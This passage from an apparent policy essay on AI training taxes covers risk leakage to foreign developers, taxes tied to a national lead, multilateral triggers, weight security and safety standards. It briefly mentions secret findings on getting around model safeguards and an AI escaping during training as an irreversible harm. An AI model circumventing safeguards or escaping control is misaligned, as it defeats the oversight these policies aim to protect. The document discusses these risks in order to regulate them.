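But the money goes to safety only if the law reserves it for that purpose, as Faivre and Cen point out. They cite as a precedent the fees that tobacco companies pay to help fund the agency regulating them. More money also doesn't guarantee useful results. Research helps with leakage only if foreign developers apply it, and a government may prefer to keep some of the most useful findings secret, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards.

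Raising money conflicts with reducing training. The Tax Policy Center argues that a tax that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI. A tax that leads developers to give up most of their frontier training would raise little money for research. A low tax that pays for safety work and barely reduces training would cause less leakage, but nearly all of its benefit would depend on that work succeeding.

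### Keeping the slowdown within the lead

A smaller tax does not necessarily reduce the leakage rate. If a quarter of the base-case tax led home developers to give up 5 units and foreign developers to add 2, risk would fall by 5 units at home and rise by 6 abroad, so leakage would still be 120 percent. Global risk would still rise, but by 1 unit instead of 4.

Keeping the tax small helps when there is a threshold above which leakage may jump. The clearest one is the point where a foreign developer overtakes the domestic leader. A government could therefore tie the tax rate to the domestic leader's measured lead, for instance by charging the full rate while the lead is more than six months and nothing once it falls below three.

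Setting the tax according to the lead over China needs better measurements of that lead than anyone has. The American and British governments' estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from four to eight months, and a tax based on an eight-month lead could be far too high if the true lead was four. Taxed developers would also have a reason to exaggerate their rivals' progress.

Publishing better measurements might change how developers behave. According to Jensen and colleagues, a study by Emery-Xu and others found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A shrinking lead could create a similar situation, and that is also when the government would stop charging the tax under this rule.

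Even a delay within the lead only postpones the danger unless researchers use the time to find and fix problems, or governments use it to prepare. At Gan's rate, a 30 percent fall in danger takes about four months, but it would take about six if taxed companies saved money by cutting safety research by a third. The government could tax companies less if they kept their safety teams at full strength, but it would also need to check what those teams were doing.

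### Taxes that start when other countries join

A country worried about leakage can pass a tax now and delay its start until other countries have passed one too. The tax might take effect, for example, once countries with 80 percent of the world's frontier compute have passed one. Until then, the country loses none of its lead. If every country in the base case joined and cut its training by a fifth, global risk would fall from 190 to 152, and training would have no untaxed country to move to.

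The tax might never start, because a country that is behind may prefer an untaxed race, particularly if it expects to catch up. Governments could also pass the tax but not collect it, so the law would need a test of enforcement, such as the certification that Trager and colleagues propose. Developers that expected the tax to start soon might rush to finish their largest training runs first.

Trager and colleagues recommend that a small group of countries begin and let others join later. They think a small group may help bring about a wider agreement, because its members have an alternative if the wider talks fail. An AI tax could start the same way, with a low rate that rises as more countries join. Even the low rate would cause some leakage, so the group would do best to begin with measures that make training safer without reducing it much.

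### Combining the remedies

Several modest measures can together bring risk leakage below 100 percent, even if each alone would fail to do so or barely succeed. The table shows three such measures, each weaker than the examples at the start of this section.

| Change to the base case | Risk leakage |
|---|---|
| Home training becomes 5 percent safer | 100 percent |
| Foreign developers add 6 units instead of 8 | 90 percent |
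| All foreign training falls in intensity from 3 to 2.9 | 101 percent |
| The first two changes together | 75 percent |
| All three changes | 60 percent |

Some remedies work against each other. A foreign government whose developers can't buy chips may be less willing to let inspectors in or to adopt safety methods from the country that cut them off. Belfield's proposal is meant to avoid this by offering chips to countries that accept rules and inspections. This gives countries a reason to take part, but training abroad will grow as they qualify. In the base case, leakage would still exceed 100 percent if a country's developers added more than 10 units of training and only that added training improved from 3 to 2.

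Protecting model weights from theft has fewer drawbacks. It makes domestic training safer and makes it harder for foreign developers to benefit from the leader's work. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal staff, but not the most capable governments. A tax could reward companies for reaching higher levels, but a government could also require companies to reach them.

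### When a standard works better than a tax

A standard requires certain precautions no matter how much a developer would pay to avoid them. This matters most when the harm is irreversible. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before. For example, if a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a careless run, a $100 million tax will not deter the developer.

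A safety standard can also reduce risk at home without displacing much training. Suppose it cuts the risk from each unit of home training by 10 percent, and the cost of complying leads home developers to train 2 fewer units. If 40 percent of that training reappears abroad, as in the base case, foreign developers add 0.8 units. Risk falls by 11.8 units at home and rises by 2.4 abroad, so leakage is about 20 percent. Global risk falls from 190 to 180.6, whereas the base-case tax raises it to 194.

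Guerreiro and colleagues find that a rule also solves the problem of optimistic developers. In their model, the regulator limits how many people may take part in a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or have the developer withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The rule produces the best outcome for society, which no tax at a fixed rate per user can guarantee. A tax could match it by taking all of a developer's revenue whenever it departed from the best choice, but that would effectively ban every other choice.

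Their result needs some caution when the danger is catastrophic, because the harm in their model comes from people using a system and ends when the developer withdraws it. An AI that escapes during training or a trial can't be withdrawn, so the checks have to come earlier. Belfield suggests regulators could require a risk assessment before a large training run begins, and eventually refuse permission if the risk is too high. Their model also has only one developer and no foreign rivals, so we can't use it to tell whether a strict standard would drive training abroad.

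Standards have practical weaknesses too. A regulator has to know which precautions work. A developer that already meets the standard also has no reason to do more, whereas a risk-based tax keeps rewarding further care. In the United States, a tax is also easier to pass. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can approve tax laws by a simple majority through the budget reconciliation process, while other laws often need a supermajority in the Senate. A government that can do both could require the precautions it is sure about and tax the remaining risk.
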